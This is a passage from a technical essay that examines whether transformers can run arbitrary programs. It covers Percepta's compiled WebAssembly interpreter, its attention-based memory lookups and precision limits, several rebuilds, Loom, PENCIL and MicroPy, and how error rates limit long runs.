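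This efficiency requires wider vectors for longer runs, so a longer run may need a network with more weights, though the numbers in the network need only fixed precision. Li and colleagues also give two constructions with fixed width and logarithmic precision. In one, the model passes vectors as well as tokens from each step to the next. The other adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the text and is now common in frontier models. Whether a plain transformer of fixed width can do the same is an open question.

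In all three constructions the program is built into the weights, so a network made for sorting can only sort. The network is a general-purpose computer only if the built-in program is an interpreter that runs a user's program kept in memory. Percepta took this approach. The following table compares the assumptions of the main results.

| Result | Setting | Precision | Length and memory | What it establishes |
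|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022 | One forward pass | Grows with log n | Input of any length n, fixed number of layers | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Pérez, Barceló and Marinković, 2021 | Decoding loop | Arbitrary | Unlimited text | Any Turing machine |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023 | Decoding loop | Grows with the log of the text's length | Unlimited text | Any Turing machine, one token per step |
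| Giannou and colleagues | Looped transformer | Error shrinks as attention sharpens | Fixed memory; width grows with its log | One SUBLEQ instruction per loop |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt | That of the existing model | Unlimited string outside the context window | Any Turing machine, up to about n³ calls per step |
| Li and colleagues | Decoding loop, three designs | Fixed, or grows with the log of the run | Unlimited text | Word-RAM programs at logarithmic or log-squared overhead |

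### Style sheets and goats

Universality turns up in unexpected places, such as CSS, the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. In February 2026 the programmer Lyra Rebane published x86CSS, an emulator of Intel's 8086 processor written entirely in CSS. A standard compiler turns a C program into 8086 machine code, and the emulator runs it. The emulator has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default. It lacks some of the processor's features because Rebane added only the instructions that the chosen programs needed. Hackaday (2026), a website about hobby electronics and computing, described its resources as just enough for a demo program. Rebane says that writing CSS directly would be much faster than emulating an old processor in it, and gives fun and art as the reasons for the project.

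de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, proved that a strategy game from 1999 is Turing complete. The basic part is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and from which one can build any logic circuit. As de Wynter shows in *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, a goat on a strip of grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. When the gate fires, the game removes the input goats and places a new one on the output track, while other goats, standing on ice, signal that a gate is ready. De Wynter also built a working perceptron, a very simple artificial neuron, out of three larger gates.

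De Wynter argues against crediting language models with morality or understanding, on the grounds that the same network could be built from goats or LEGO. The argument also bears on premise 3. Unlike Putnam's rock, these systems follow a program's rules whatever the input, so the claim that they compute is not empty. A gate or a perceptron alone is only a small circuit, but getting from there to universality requires little more than a loop and a supply of memory. Universality can't be what makes laptops useful, because a strategy game has it too.

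### Beyond universality

When people call a laptop a general-purpose computer, they mean that one fixed machine can run programs its makers never thought of, that running each program takes little more computation than its steps require, and that the machine has enough memory and makes few enough errors to finish. x86CSS can load new programs but is too slow and too small to be useful. A transformer with a sorting program in its weights may be efficient, but it can't load other programs. Gemini with its 2,027 rules can run any program, but it would take a billion calls to move one cell to the right.

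Percepta's interpreter does better on each count if it performs as Tzamos reports. Premise 3 is then true almost by definition, and Turing completeness adds very little to the case for it. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, that the system runs arbitrary programs reliably and efficiently.

Strictly speaking, no machine ever built is universal. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, so it is a finite automaton, and some programs are too big for it. A language model is limited in the same way, because only finitely many texts fit in its context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a real example). We ignore this limit for laptops because it comes from the amount of memory, not the design of the processor, and we can fairly do the same for transformers.

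The limit affects the two machines differently. A laptop overwrites its memory, so it can count to a billion using only 30 bits. Giannou and colleagues' looped transformer also overwrites its memory. But a model that only appends to its text uses up some of its context window with every step, even if the program needs almost no memory, so the window limits how long a program can run as well as how much data it can store. At Percepta's maximum of five tokens per instruction, a 256,000-token window holds about 51,000 instructions, which a laptop executes in well under a millisecond.

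A scaffold that trims the trace can lift this limit. Developers can also lengthen the window, but this is harder than adding memory to a laptop because the same attention heads must then distinguish more addresses. Processors have a mild version of this problem, since one with 32-bit addresses can't reach beyond 4 gigabytes. The problem can appear much earlier in a transformer. With the layer-norm hash and 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring cells become indistinguishable before the tape head is a hundred cells from its starting point.

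## How a transformer runs a program, step by step

Premise 2 is that a transformer can run arbitrary programs internally, reliably and efficiently. The simplest case to test is a transformer whose weights engineers calculate directly, because the result doesn't depend on training. Percepta's machine is an example. Most of its design follows from the problem of how attention can read a numbered memory cell.

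### Percepta's machine

In the code that Tzamos prints, the network has seven layers and represents each token as a vector of 36 numbers. Each layer has 18 attention heads, whose queries and keys have two numbers each, compared with 64 in the original transformer. By that code, the layers hold about 63,500 weights in total, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. Qwen 3.5 4B, the language model into which Agrawal compiled a processor, is roughly 60,000 times as large.

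The 36 numbers work like a processor's registers, the few slots that hold the values it is using. daily.dev's *I Built a Tiny Computer Inside a Transformer* describes another small machine in these terms. Each slot holds one of the program's variables, attention heads fetch values, feed-forward parts calculate, and each layer is one step of the machine. A later layer can reuse a slot once its old value is no longer needed.

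To use Percepta's machine, a programmer writes a program in C, and a compiler turns it into WebAssembly instructions, which go into the prompt as tokens. The weights hold only the interpreter, so they stay the same for every program.

The model can't overwrite its earlier output, so a variable's current value is the one most recently recorded in the trace. Tzamos describes each attention head as a shared array. At each token, the model stores one value at some index in the array and may then read one value from another index. The stored value can be a token or an intermediate result that the network calculated while choosing an earlier token.

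Two of the most important quantities are the instruction pointer and the stack depth. The instruction pointer, Tzamos's name for the program counter, is the position of the current instruction. The stack depth is the number of values on the stack. Both change by small amounts at each step, so the model can recover them without an index by adding up all the changes so far.

Attention gives only averages, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but this machine converts them back into sums. If every key is the same, every position gets the same score, and the head returns the average of all the values. Suppose the trace has 15 tokens. Two record a stack change of +1, one records −1, and the rest record 0. The average is 1/15, and multiplying it by the number of tokens gives a stack depth of 1. The feed-forward parts can do this multiplication because each of their units multiplies two numbers.

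### From 3 + 5 to halt

The program for 3 + 5 has four instructions, written between braces. Each is a name followed by four bytes. The first two are `i32.const 03 00 00 00` and `i32.const 05 00 00 00`. The last two, `i32.add` and `output`, take no number, so their bytes are all zero. The prefix "i32" means a 32-bit integer, which is written as four bytes with the lowest byte first. The number 300, for example, is `2C 01 00 00`, or 44 + 1 × 256.

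The model then produces the trace, one token per forward pass:

1. The instruction pointer is 0, so a head fetches the first instruction, which puts 3 on the stack. The model writes `03 00 00 00` and then `commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0)`. The +1 records that the stack has grown by one. Tzamos doesn't explain the other two entries, which look like flags for storing a result on the stack and for taking a branch.
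2. The instruction pointer is now 1, and the model writes `05 00 00 00` and another commit with +1. The stack depth is 2.
3. The third instruction is an addition. Heads look up the values in stack slots 2 and 1, which are 5 and 3. The feed-forward parts add them, and the model writes `08 00 00 00` and a commit with −1, because two values have become one. The depth is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
4. The fourth instruction outputs the top of the stack. A head looks up slot 1 and finds 8, and the model writes `out(08)`.
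5. No instructions remain, so the model writes `halt`.

If each item in the trace is one token, the calculation takes 17 tokens. A jump works the same way, except that the instruction pointer changes by the distance to the target instead of by 1.

Tzamos doesn't describe how the feed-forward parts add, but *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, an independent rebuild of the machine, explains one way. Each feed-forward unit computes max(0, gate) × value. For an addition unit, the gate is 1 if the current instruction is an addition and 0 otherwise, and the value is the sum of the top two numbers on the stack, so the unit outputs the sum during an addition and 0 during any other instruction. The multiplication unit uses one operand as the gate and the other as the value, which gives their product as long as the gate isn't negative. For comparisons, a pair of units computes max(0, a − b) − max(0, a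 − b − 1), which for whole numbers is 1 if a is greater than b and 0 otherwise.

The network must then turn a result into a token. In the rebuild, each candidate token t gets a score of 2tR − t² for a result R. If R is 8, candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 63, 64 and 63, so the model picks 8. The same formula solves the harder problem of reading memory.

### A memory cell on a parabola

In step 3 above, a head had to find stack slot 2 among everything the model had stored. Percepta's method gives whatever the model stores at address j the key (2j, −j²). To read address i, the head uses the query (i, 1). The score is the dot product:

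(2j, −j²) · (i, 1) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The i² is the same for every key, so only the second term affects which key wins. It is zero when j = i and takes something away for every other address. To read address 3 when addresses 1 to 4 are in use, the scores are:

| Address j | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = 9 |
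| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |

Address 3 wins by a margin of 1. The margin over a neighbour is always 1, however large the addresses are.

A copy of Tzamos's post saved on 22 March prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. With that key, the score would be 2ij + j², which increases with j, so every lookup would return the highest address in use. For the query (3, 1), the four scores would be 7, 16, 27 and 40. The omission is clearly a slip, because Tzamos calls the quadratic term a penalty in the next sentence. Both *WASM Interpreter Transformer* and the rebuild described in austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* include the minus sign.

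Each key needs two numbers. With only one, the score is the key multiplied by the query, so the highest-scoring key is always either the largest or the smallest. The second number lets any key in between score highest.

### Rounding at address 4,097

A margin of 1 is safe with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Above that it can represent only even numbers, then only multiples of 4, and so on. The winning score at address i is i², which reaches 2²⁴ at address 4,096.

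The lookup first fails at the next address. Address 4,097 should score 16,785,409, and its two neighbours should each score one less. The computer can't represent the odd number, so it rounds the winning score down to 16,785,408, and all three addresses tie. The problem gets worse as addresses grow. WebAssembly allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes, and at the top of the first page, 32-bit numbers as large as the scores are 256 apart. A lookup there can't reliably distinguish an address from others within about a dozen cells. Multiplying all the keys by a constant doesn't help, because the rounding errors grow in the same proportion.

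This is still much better than the layer-norm hash, which fails before address 100 in the same arithmetic. One remedy is to use 64-bit numbers, which can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ and so keep the lookup exact up to about address 95 million. Language models, however, often use 16-bit formats to save memory. In *LM2*, a paper on compiling a small language model into a larger one, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) point out that the common bfloat16 format can represent every whole number only up to 256. If all the arithmetic used bfloat16, Percepta's lookup would be reliable only up to address 16.

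Another remedy is to write addresses in binary, as Giannou and colleagues did, which keeps the scores small. But a thousand addresses then need keys of ten numbers, and Percepta's fast search requires keys of only two.

Tzamos doesn't say which number format Percepta used. The format matters because his guarantee that the transformer executes every correct program correctly holds only if the lookups are exact. Short test programs are unlikely to reveal a problem, because their stack and memory rarely reach address 4,097.

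### Two values in one slot

The 3 + 5 example contains a second difficulty. The model stored 3 in stack slot 1 in its first step and 8 in the same slot in its third. Both entries have the key (2, −1), so they get the same score when the output instruction looks up slot 1. Tzamos says that his attention takes the average when keys tie, which would give 5.5 here instead of 8.

He also says that a lookup should return the value "most recently stored" at an address, so the machine must break such ties in favour of the newest entry. The formula in the post doesn't do this. The machine can't stop averaging tied entries altogether, because the heads that compute running sums rely on it. In those heads every key ties, and the head must return the average over all of them. So the two kinds of head need different rules for ties. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* has a setting that lists which heads add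 values up and which select a single entry.

A simple way to favour new entries is to add to the key a small bonus that grows with the step number. The bonus must stay below 1, or a recent entry at a neighbouring address could score higher than the right one. Over a million steps, each step can add at most a millionth. Such small increments use up so much precision that, even with 64-bit numbers, the highest safe address falls from about 95 million to about 65,000.

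*Transformer VM*, AbdelStark's rebuild in the programming language Rust, keeps a separate history for each address. Each write adds the point (step, value) to that address's history. A read uses the query (1, 0), so each entry's score is its step number and the latest entry scores highest. This avoids both the rounding problem and the ties, but the software must pick the right history before attention starts, so attention no longer finds the address.

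*WASM Interpreter Transformer* uses a separate analysis, before the program runs, to work out where each local variable gets its value and how memory addresses correspond. The results are added to each token's position vector. The model still does the arithmetic and tracks the stack depth. However, a new program needs a new analysis as well as new tokens, so this is less of a stored-program computer than Percepta's model. Li and colleagues' theoretical construction finds the newest entry with attention alone.

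### Twenty comparisons instead of a million

The lookup described so far is ordinary attention, which compares the query with every stored key. The lookup can be faster when each key has only two numbers, because each key is then a point on a plane and the query is a direction. The dot product measures how far a point lies in that direction, so the best match is the key furthest along it.

A rubber band stretched around all the points would form their convex hull. The furthest point in any direction is always one of the hull's corners. A point inside the band is a weighted average of some of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't be higher than all of them. The search can therefore ignore every point inside.

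The software also doesn't need to check every corner. Along the upper side of the hull, the score rises to a single peak and then falls. By comparing two neighbouring corners in the middle, the software can tell which side the peak is on and discard the other half. Suppose it is looking for address 3 among addresses 1 to 8. Addresses 4 and 5 score 8 and 5, so the peak is at 4 or below. Addresses 2 and 3 score 8 and 9, so the peak is at 3 or 4. Address 3 scores 9 and address 4 scores 8, so the peak is at 3. This search takes three comparisons instead of eight, and a search through a million keys takes about 20.

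Percepta's software updates the hull as the model generates tokens. The hull doesn't exclude any of the memory keys, because the points (2j, −j²) lie on a parabola, so each one is a corner of the hull. The speedup comes entirely from the single peak in the scores along the hull. Austegard.com reached the same conclusion and called the emphasis on the hull "slightly misleading". In its rebuild, the fast lookup was about 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries, and the projected speedup at a million entries is between 100 and 200 times.

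For memory reads, the search structure is effectively an index sorted by address. An ordinary interpreter also finds a variable by its address, usually in a single step. Percepta has made attention much more efficient at memory reads, but not faster than normal memory.

The fast search finds only the best key, so it replaces softmax with what Tzamos calls hard-max attention, which gives that key all the weight. The code he prints uses PyTorch's standard attention instead, which divides the scores by √2 and then applies softmax. In the example with four addresses, address 3 would get only 49 percent of the weight, and addresses 2 and 4 about 24 percent each. The two methods agree only if the model's weights make the scores much larger. Multiplying the query by 30 is enough to reduce each neighbour's share of the weight to less than a billionth.

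To fetch a stored number, attention only has to select one key. Language models, however, often blend information from many positions, which hard-max attention can do only when keys tie exactly. The selected key also changes abruptly as the query changes, which is relevant to the dispute over whether the process is differentiable. As a compromise, Tzamos proposes finding the k best keys and applying softmax only to those. The software would keep several nested hulls to find them, because the second-best key may lie just inside the outermost hull. The method also works with three-number keys, but it becomes less efficient as keys get longer. He says Percepta is still exploring how much the two-number limit would weaken a large trained model.

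### Thirty thousand tokens a second

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. This is plausible for such a small network, because its layers require about two billion multiplications a second, which one processor core can manage. Besides the Sudoku solver, the demonstrations included the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. According to daily.dev, it ran at the same rate.

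The famously hard Sudoku took less than three minutes, or up to 5.4 million tokens at 30,000 tokens a second. If all 126 heads had scanned the whole trace at every token, they would have computed nearly two quadrillion scores, which would have taken about two days at ten billion scores a second. The fast search makes this impractical calculation feasible, which is an advance over ordinary decoding for very long traces.

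This is slow for a computer. At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens a second is 6,000 instructions a second. The Sudoku took roughly a million instructions, which a laptop running the same solver directly would execute in about a millisecond. At the reported rate, a million tokens take about half a minute and a million five-token instructions take nearly three minutes, which is slower than the "millions of steps in seconds" that Tzamos describes in the summary.

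Tzamos gives no time for the same programs on an ordinary WebAssembly interpreter. He also doesn't compare his method with the one he wants to replace, in which a language model writes a program and ordinary software runs it, though that comparison would be the most informative. He doesn't name the processor or say how many Sudoku puzzles the 100 percent accuracy covers. "Efficiently" in premise 2 is therefore justified if it means that the computation per step hardly grows as the program runs, but not if it means that running a program this way takes about as much computation as running it normally.

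### What other people rebuilt

The original post came without code or weights, but Percepta later released transformer-vm. An *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, which adapts the code to Apple's machine-learning library, lists the release's parts, including a WebAssembly interpreter, a second interpreter to check it against, code that generates the weights, and a scheduler. The scheduler uses mixed-integer linear programming, a general method for finding the best arrangement under fixed constraints, presumably to decide which layer does each operation and which of the vector's slots holds each result. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes the system as a dedicated machine for running traces, not a general language model.

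Percepta also published a follow-up post, "Constructing an LLM-Computer", which PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* summarises as a way to turn traditional programs into weights. Tzamos had suggested this in March as a next step that would remove the need to supply a program as tokens. The port has a "specialization path", which probably also turns programs into weights.

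Austegard.com's rebuild is useful evidence because it began from the March post alone. A software architect with no background in machine-learning research directed an AI system, which did most of the work in a day and a half on a rented machine without a graphics processor. The resulting network has the same width and two-number heads as Percepta's. It has 12 instructions, uses only 5 of the 18 heads, and has 964 compiled weights. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, its trace matched that of an ordinary interpreter token for token. It also improves on how the original design tracks stack depth. Each token can read the depth from the token before it and add the latest change, which is simpler and takes less computation than averaging the whole history and multiplying.

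oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* has since grown and now lists 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly's 32-bit integer operations, along with tools that convert C programs. The reported speeds are 2.1 to 3.1 million steps a second in Python and 67 to 126 million in Mojo, a faster language. These speeds are hard to reconcile with running a full forward pass for each step. Two million steps a second leaves half a microsecond per step, about as long as Python takes to start one calculation in a numerical library. The benchmarks probably measure a program that performs the same lookups and operations without running the whole network, so they are weak evidence of how fast Percepta's machine runs.

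The two other rebuilds also passed their tests. Like Percepta's, *WASM Interpreter Transformer* has seven layers, but it uses vectors of 86 numbers. It supports 19 operations and ran all 50 of its test programs correctly. AbdelStark's version can run each program on an ordinary interpreter alongside the transformer and stop at the first difference between them. It calculated a Fibonacci number in 103 steps at about 10,500 steps a second, in the same range as Percepta's speed.

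Several people have built working versions, so there is little doubt that attention can serve as exact memory and that feed-forward layers can carry out instructions. But because they mostly tested short programs, the evidence that the machine stays correct over millions of steps still comes mainly from Percepta's own demonstrations.

### Loom keeps the whole computer in one matrix

*Loom*, which Mehmet Kerem Turkcan of Columbia University published in April 2026, is a looped transformer like Giannou and colleagues' machine. It avoids the growing trace by keeping the program, the data and the program counter in one matrix, a grid of numbers whose size never changes. Each forward pass executes one instruction and returns the updated matrix. The machine stops when the program counter reaches 0.

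Giannou and colleagues' machine had a single instruction, but Loom has 22. It fits them into only eight layers by turning every operation into a subtraction. To add 3 to 5, it calculates 5 − (−3). To copy a number, it subtracts 0, and to increase a number by 1, it subtracts −1. An early layer prepares the two numbers each instruction needs, and a single later layer does the subtraction for all the instructions. Turkcan checked this later layer on all 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit numbers.

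The matrix stores every binary digit as −1 or +1. Small rounding errors could build up over repeated passes, so the eighth layer resets any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 to exactly that number. The decoding loop in Percepta's machine has a similar effect, because choosing a token discards any small error in the scores. Loom also overwrites its memory, so an address never holds both an old value and a new one. Ties can still occur in its FIND instruction, which searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value appears twice, FIND returns a meaningless average of the two addresses.

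The following comparison adds to one on the *Loom* project page. The instruction rate for Percepta assumes five tokens per instruction.

| | Percepta | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7 layers, vectors of 36 numbers | 8 layers, vectors of 146 to 164 numbers |
| Where the program is | Tokens in the prompt | Columns of the matrix |
| Working memory | A trace that grows with every step | A fixed matrix of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 columns |
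| Forward passes per instruction | Up to 5 | 1 |
| Cost of a memory read | Grows with the logarithm of the trace | Constant |
| Whole numbers | 32 bits | 8 bits |
| Reported speed | About 6,000 instructions a second on an ordinary processor | About 100 a second on a graphics card |

The standard version of Loom has 1,024 columns and 4.7 million weights, 99.9 percent of which are zero. It holds up to 928 instructions but only 64 numbers of data. Each number has 8 bits, so it must lie between −128 and 127, and a program that lists Fibonacci numbers must stop at 89. A larger memory needs a larger matrix, so every pass requires more computation, even if the program uses only a few cells.

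With so little space, the choice of instructions makes a large difference. Turkcan's Sudoku solver at first took 1,085 instructions, because the machine couldn't write to an address the program had calculated, so the compiler had to generate a separate branch for every cell of the puzzle. Adding a STORE instruction, which writes to a calculated address, reduced the solver to 284 instructions, few enough to fit in the smallest version of the machine.

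Loom passed all 111 of its tests, which covered every instruction as well as compiled C programs of up to 1,000 steps. It can also run on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, but each step there takes about 0.3 seconds. Even on the graphics card, it is too slow for some of its demonstrations, such as a simple 3D shooting game that needs about 500 steps, or five seconds, per update. For interactive use, Turkcan provides an ordinary interpreter that executes the same instructions without the transformer. He reports no time for the Sudoku solver, but a run of a million instructions would take nearly three hours on the graphics card.

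## Whether a transformer can learn to run programs

Percepta's machine and Loom prove that a transformer can run programs, but engineers calculated their weights, so neither shows that training would produce such a transformer. Gradient descent sets the weights of the language models people use, and it can fail to find weights that would work. Multiplication is a good example of how large that failure can be.

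*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, from UChicago News, describes an experiment in which researchers trained transformers of 2 to 12 layers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Every model scored below 1 percent. Training had settled in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps, though much better weights may exist elsewhere. The later digits of a product depend on earlier partial results, which the models had not learned to keep.

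Writing the partial results down helps only if each written step is small enough. The six-layer transformer in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) learned to split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and compute them correctly. But the training format required it to add as many as nine products in a single step, and it scored 0 percent on whole problems, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The paper attributes this failure to the network's lack of depth. However, threshold circuits of fixed depth can add many numbers at once, so training may have missed weights that would work.

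The same task becomes easy with a better layout. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) arranges the digits so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A model with 321 weights then multiplied without error, even when the numbers were 683 times as long as those it was trained on.

A transformer can learn a procedure through training if someone first breaks the procedure into small, local steps. This makes the trace longer, and an ordinary transformer has to keep the whole trace in its context window.

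### Erasing finished work

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a model mark its finished work for deletion. The model writes a call marker, does the work, writes a separator, states the answer and ends with a return marker. Ordinary software then deletes the markers and the work, leaving only the answer and whatever came before the call.

For 47 × 86, the work might be 47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 282 + 3,760 = 4,042. After the deletion, the text reads "47 × 86 = 4,042". Calls can be nested. If the model calculates 47 × 6 digit by digit in its own call, that work is deleted first, leaving 282 for the outer calculation. An answer can also be a new call, so a loop can run indefinitely, replacing each state with the next, without the text getting longer.

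Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer with this rule can simulate any Turing machine. The number of tokens it generates grows in proportion to the number of steps the machine takes, but the text it holds at any moment grows only in proportion to the memory the machine uses. Counting to a billion would still take billions of tokens, but it would need only a short context window.

They also trained a model with 25 million weights on Einstein's puzzle, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of five houses and who owns the fish. Erasing cut the longest text from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. The model named the fish's owner correctly in 97 percent of 100 test puzzles, while the same network without erasing managed 25 percent, which is close to guessing. However, only 78 percent of the model's reasoning steps matched those of the algorithm it had learned from. Such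 mismatches are harmless in a puzzle solver that still finds the right owner, but an interpreter has to carry out each step as the program specifies.

Later, *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combined the rule with a memory outside the context window, and the same group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago used the rule to train a general interpreter.

### MicroPy

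That interpreter comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. It runs MicroPy, a very small but Turing-complete programming language with procedures that can call themselves and objects whose attributes a program can change. MicroPy has seven primitive operations, including a conditional, an equality test and Try, which undoes every change made by a failed attempt. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program represents each number as a chain of objects that hold one bit each, and adds two numbers by working along their chains.

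The model executes a program through two kinds of step. A retrieval replaces a name with what it stands for, such as a variable with its current value. A rewrite simplifies an expression, for example by replacing a conditional whose test was true with its first branch. To run `foo(bar(obj1))`, where both procedures return whatever they receive, the model retrieves the definition of `bar`, records that its parameter x is `obj1`, and retrieves the value of x. PENCIL erases this work and leaves `obj1`, which the model then passes to `foo` in the same way. At each step the model reads the definitions, variable values, pending changes and unfinished calls, all as text, and predicts only the next small change.

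Training can cover every kind of retrieval and rewrite without covering every program, because there are finitely many kinds. Xu and colleagues generated random, meaningless programs and capped their traces at 128 lines. A second generator started from rare arrangements of unfinished calls and built programs that produce them. The model had 59.5 million weights and trained for about a week on eight graphics processors.

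The tests used human-written programs for copying and flipping bits, binary addition and multiplication, and checking and solving small logic problems. The model got 100 percent of the tokens right. The longest trace, for a multiplication, was 7,552 lines long, about 60 times the training cap. No single step required the model to read more than about 2,200 tokens, well within the 4,096 it had trained with.

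This is good evidence that gradient descent can find an interpreter, and not just a collection of memorised algorithms. The evidence is somewhat narrower than the total of 252 test programs suggests, because those programs are six functions applied to inputs of different sizes, with numbers of at most 10 bits and logic problems of at most four variables. The method is also inefficient compared with a laptop, which multiplies two numbers below 1,024 in a single instruction.

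Xu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The model can't run a program whose current state doesn't fit in 4,096 tokens, and perfect scores on finite tests don't prove that it is correct on traces of every length. They trained only one model, on data from one generator. It accepts only one text format with a fixed set of names, and nobody has tried the method on an established language such as Python.

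Two experiments with narrower training data show how the model fails when the generator omits a case. In one, the model had to copy a list of 52 pending changes, longer than any list in its training. It wrote `obj182` where it should have written `obj47`, then copied the rest correctly. The output looked well formed, so nothing would have alerted a user to the mistake. In the other, every procedure in the training programs took at least one argument. On a program that used a procedure with no arguments, the model made seven wrong predictions in 3,544 lines, which was enough to spoil the run.

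The reported model handles both cases because Xu and colleagues anticipated them and added examples. This is my most serious reservation about "arbitrary programs" in premise 2. An engineer who compiles an interpreter has to get each rule right once, but someone who trains a model also has to foresee where the model might misapply it.

They also gave Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model, the MicroPy source code and asked it to predict 996 single steps. It wrote its own simulator in Python but matched only 72.6 percent of the steps, because the simulator didn't follow MicroPy's rules exactly. They point out that the comparison was unfair, since the same model could have solved the underlying sums directly in Python. The result does show that a tool returns the right answer only if the model gives it the right program.

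### The model or the model with its scaffold

Xu and colleagues claim only that the transformer is a universal computer "when paired with PENCIL scaffolding". The scaffold only deletes finished text, while the model chooses every step of the program and marks what to delete, so by the test for execution, the trained weights run the program. The erasing strengthens the case because the state between steps exists only as text, and the model has nowhere else to store an answer it has already worked out.

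The model is the processor, but it is a universal computer only together with its scaffold and as much memory as the program needs. Without the scaffold, many of the test programs would overflow the 4,096-token window before finishing.

### Learning from the screen

MicroPy's training data spelled out every step. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, tried to train a model without such data. They trained a video-generating model on recordings of computers in use to predict what would appear on the screen. The training data did not include the state of the programs that produced the picture. The long-term aim is a network that serves as the whole computer, with its processing, memory and display in one learned state.

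One version was trained on about 1,100 hours of terminal recordings, among other data. It drew readable text in plausible layouts, and in a test on cleaner, scripted recordings it got 54 percent of characters and 31 percent of whole lines right. The desktop version placed the mouse pointer with 98.7 percent accuracy when trained with images of the pointer, but with only 8.7 percent accuracy when given just the coordinates. It learned more from 110 hours of purposeful use, recorded from an AI agent, than from 1,400 hours of random clicking and typing.

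The model mostly failed at arithmetic, displaying the right answer to 4 of 100 simple problems typed into the terminal. More detailed prompts raised the score to 83 percent, but Zhuge and colleagues don't count this as computation inside the model, because such prompts can contain hints or even the answer. About half of the arithmetic captions in training had also included the answer, so the model had learned to draw the number it was given.

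They set four requirements for a complete neural computer: it must be Turing complete, users must be able to install programs that it can reuse, its behaviour must not change unless someone reprograms it, and it must have advantages over ordinary machines. Their prototypes are far from meeting these. One difference from MicroPy is that a screen recording shows the result of an addition but not the carrying. A model could in principle infer the missing steps from enough examples, but this one didn't.

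### One mistake in ten thousand steps

A learned interpreter may apply each rule correctly nearly every time and still fail on long programs. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99.99 percent accuracy per step, a run of 10,000 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest run that succeeds with probability s, about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

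| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10,000 steps | Length of run with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 37% | About 6,930 steps |
| 99.999% | 90% | About 69,300 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the feasible run ten times as long. Improving accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would extend the feasible run from hundreds of steps to thousands.

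MicroPy made no errors in tests covering 224,708 trace lines. If those lines were a random sample, that result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with an error rate as high as one in 75,000. The formula then implies that the 7,552-line multiplication would succeed about 90 percent of the time, but a program of a million lines would almost never finish correctly. Percepta's Sudoku run took up to 5.4 million tokens, and an even chance of getting them all right requires fewer than one error in about eight million tokens. Compiled weights can achieve this if their arithmetic is precise enough.

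Real models depart from the formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without visible reasoning, even the best model in this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of making no errors by turn 15. Errors became more frequent as the task went on.

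To find out why, they edited the earlier answers in the conversation. When these were all correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did, apparently because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

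Mistakes also matter less if the model can detect them. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, trained a looped transformer with only 800,000 weights to solve Sudoku. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, crosses some out on each pass, and guesses when it can't finish by deduction. If it detects a contradiction, it starts again. In one set of tests, nearly 2 percent of the digits it crossed out belonged to the solution, but it still solved 99.9 percent of the puzzles. That error rate would ruin any long calculation that had to be right the first time. The fully trained version solved 99.999 percent of 422,786 very hard puzzles. Tzamos wrote in March that learned approaches "completely stumble" on hard Sudokus, but this is no longer true.

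The output of most programs, however, is harder to check than a finished Sudoku. The learned solver is also less general than an algorithm. Davis and colleagues trained a version on puzzles of a Sudoku variant with up to 36 cells. On puzzles with 60 cells, it solved only half and gave wrong answers to 31 percent, whereas an ordinary search program would only have needed more time.

### What frontier models do without tools

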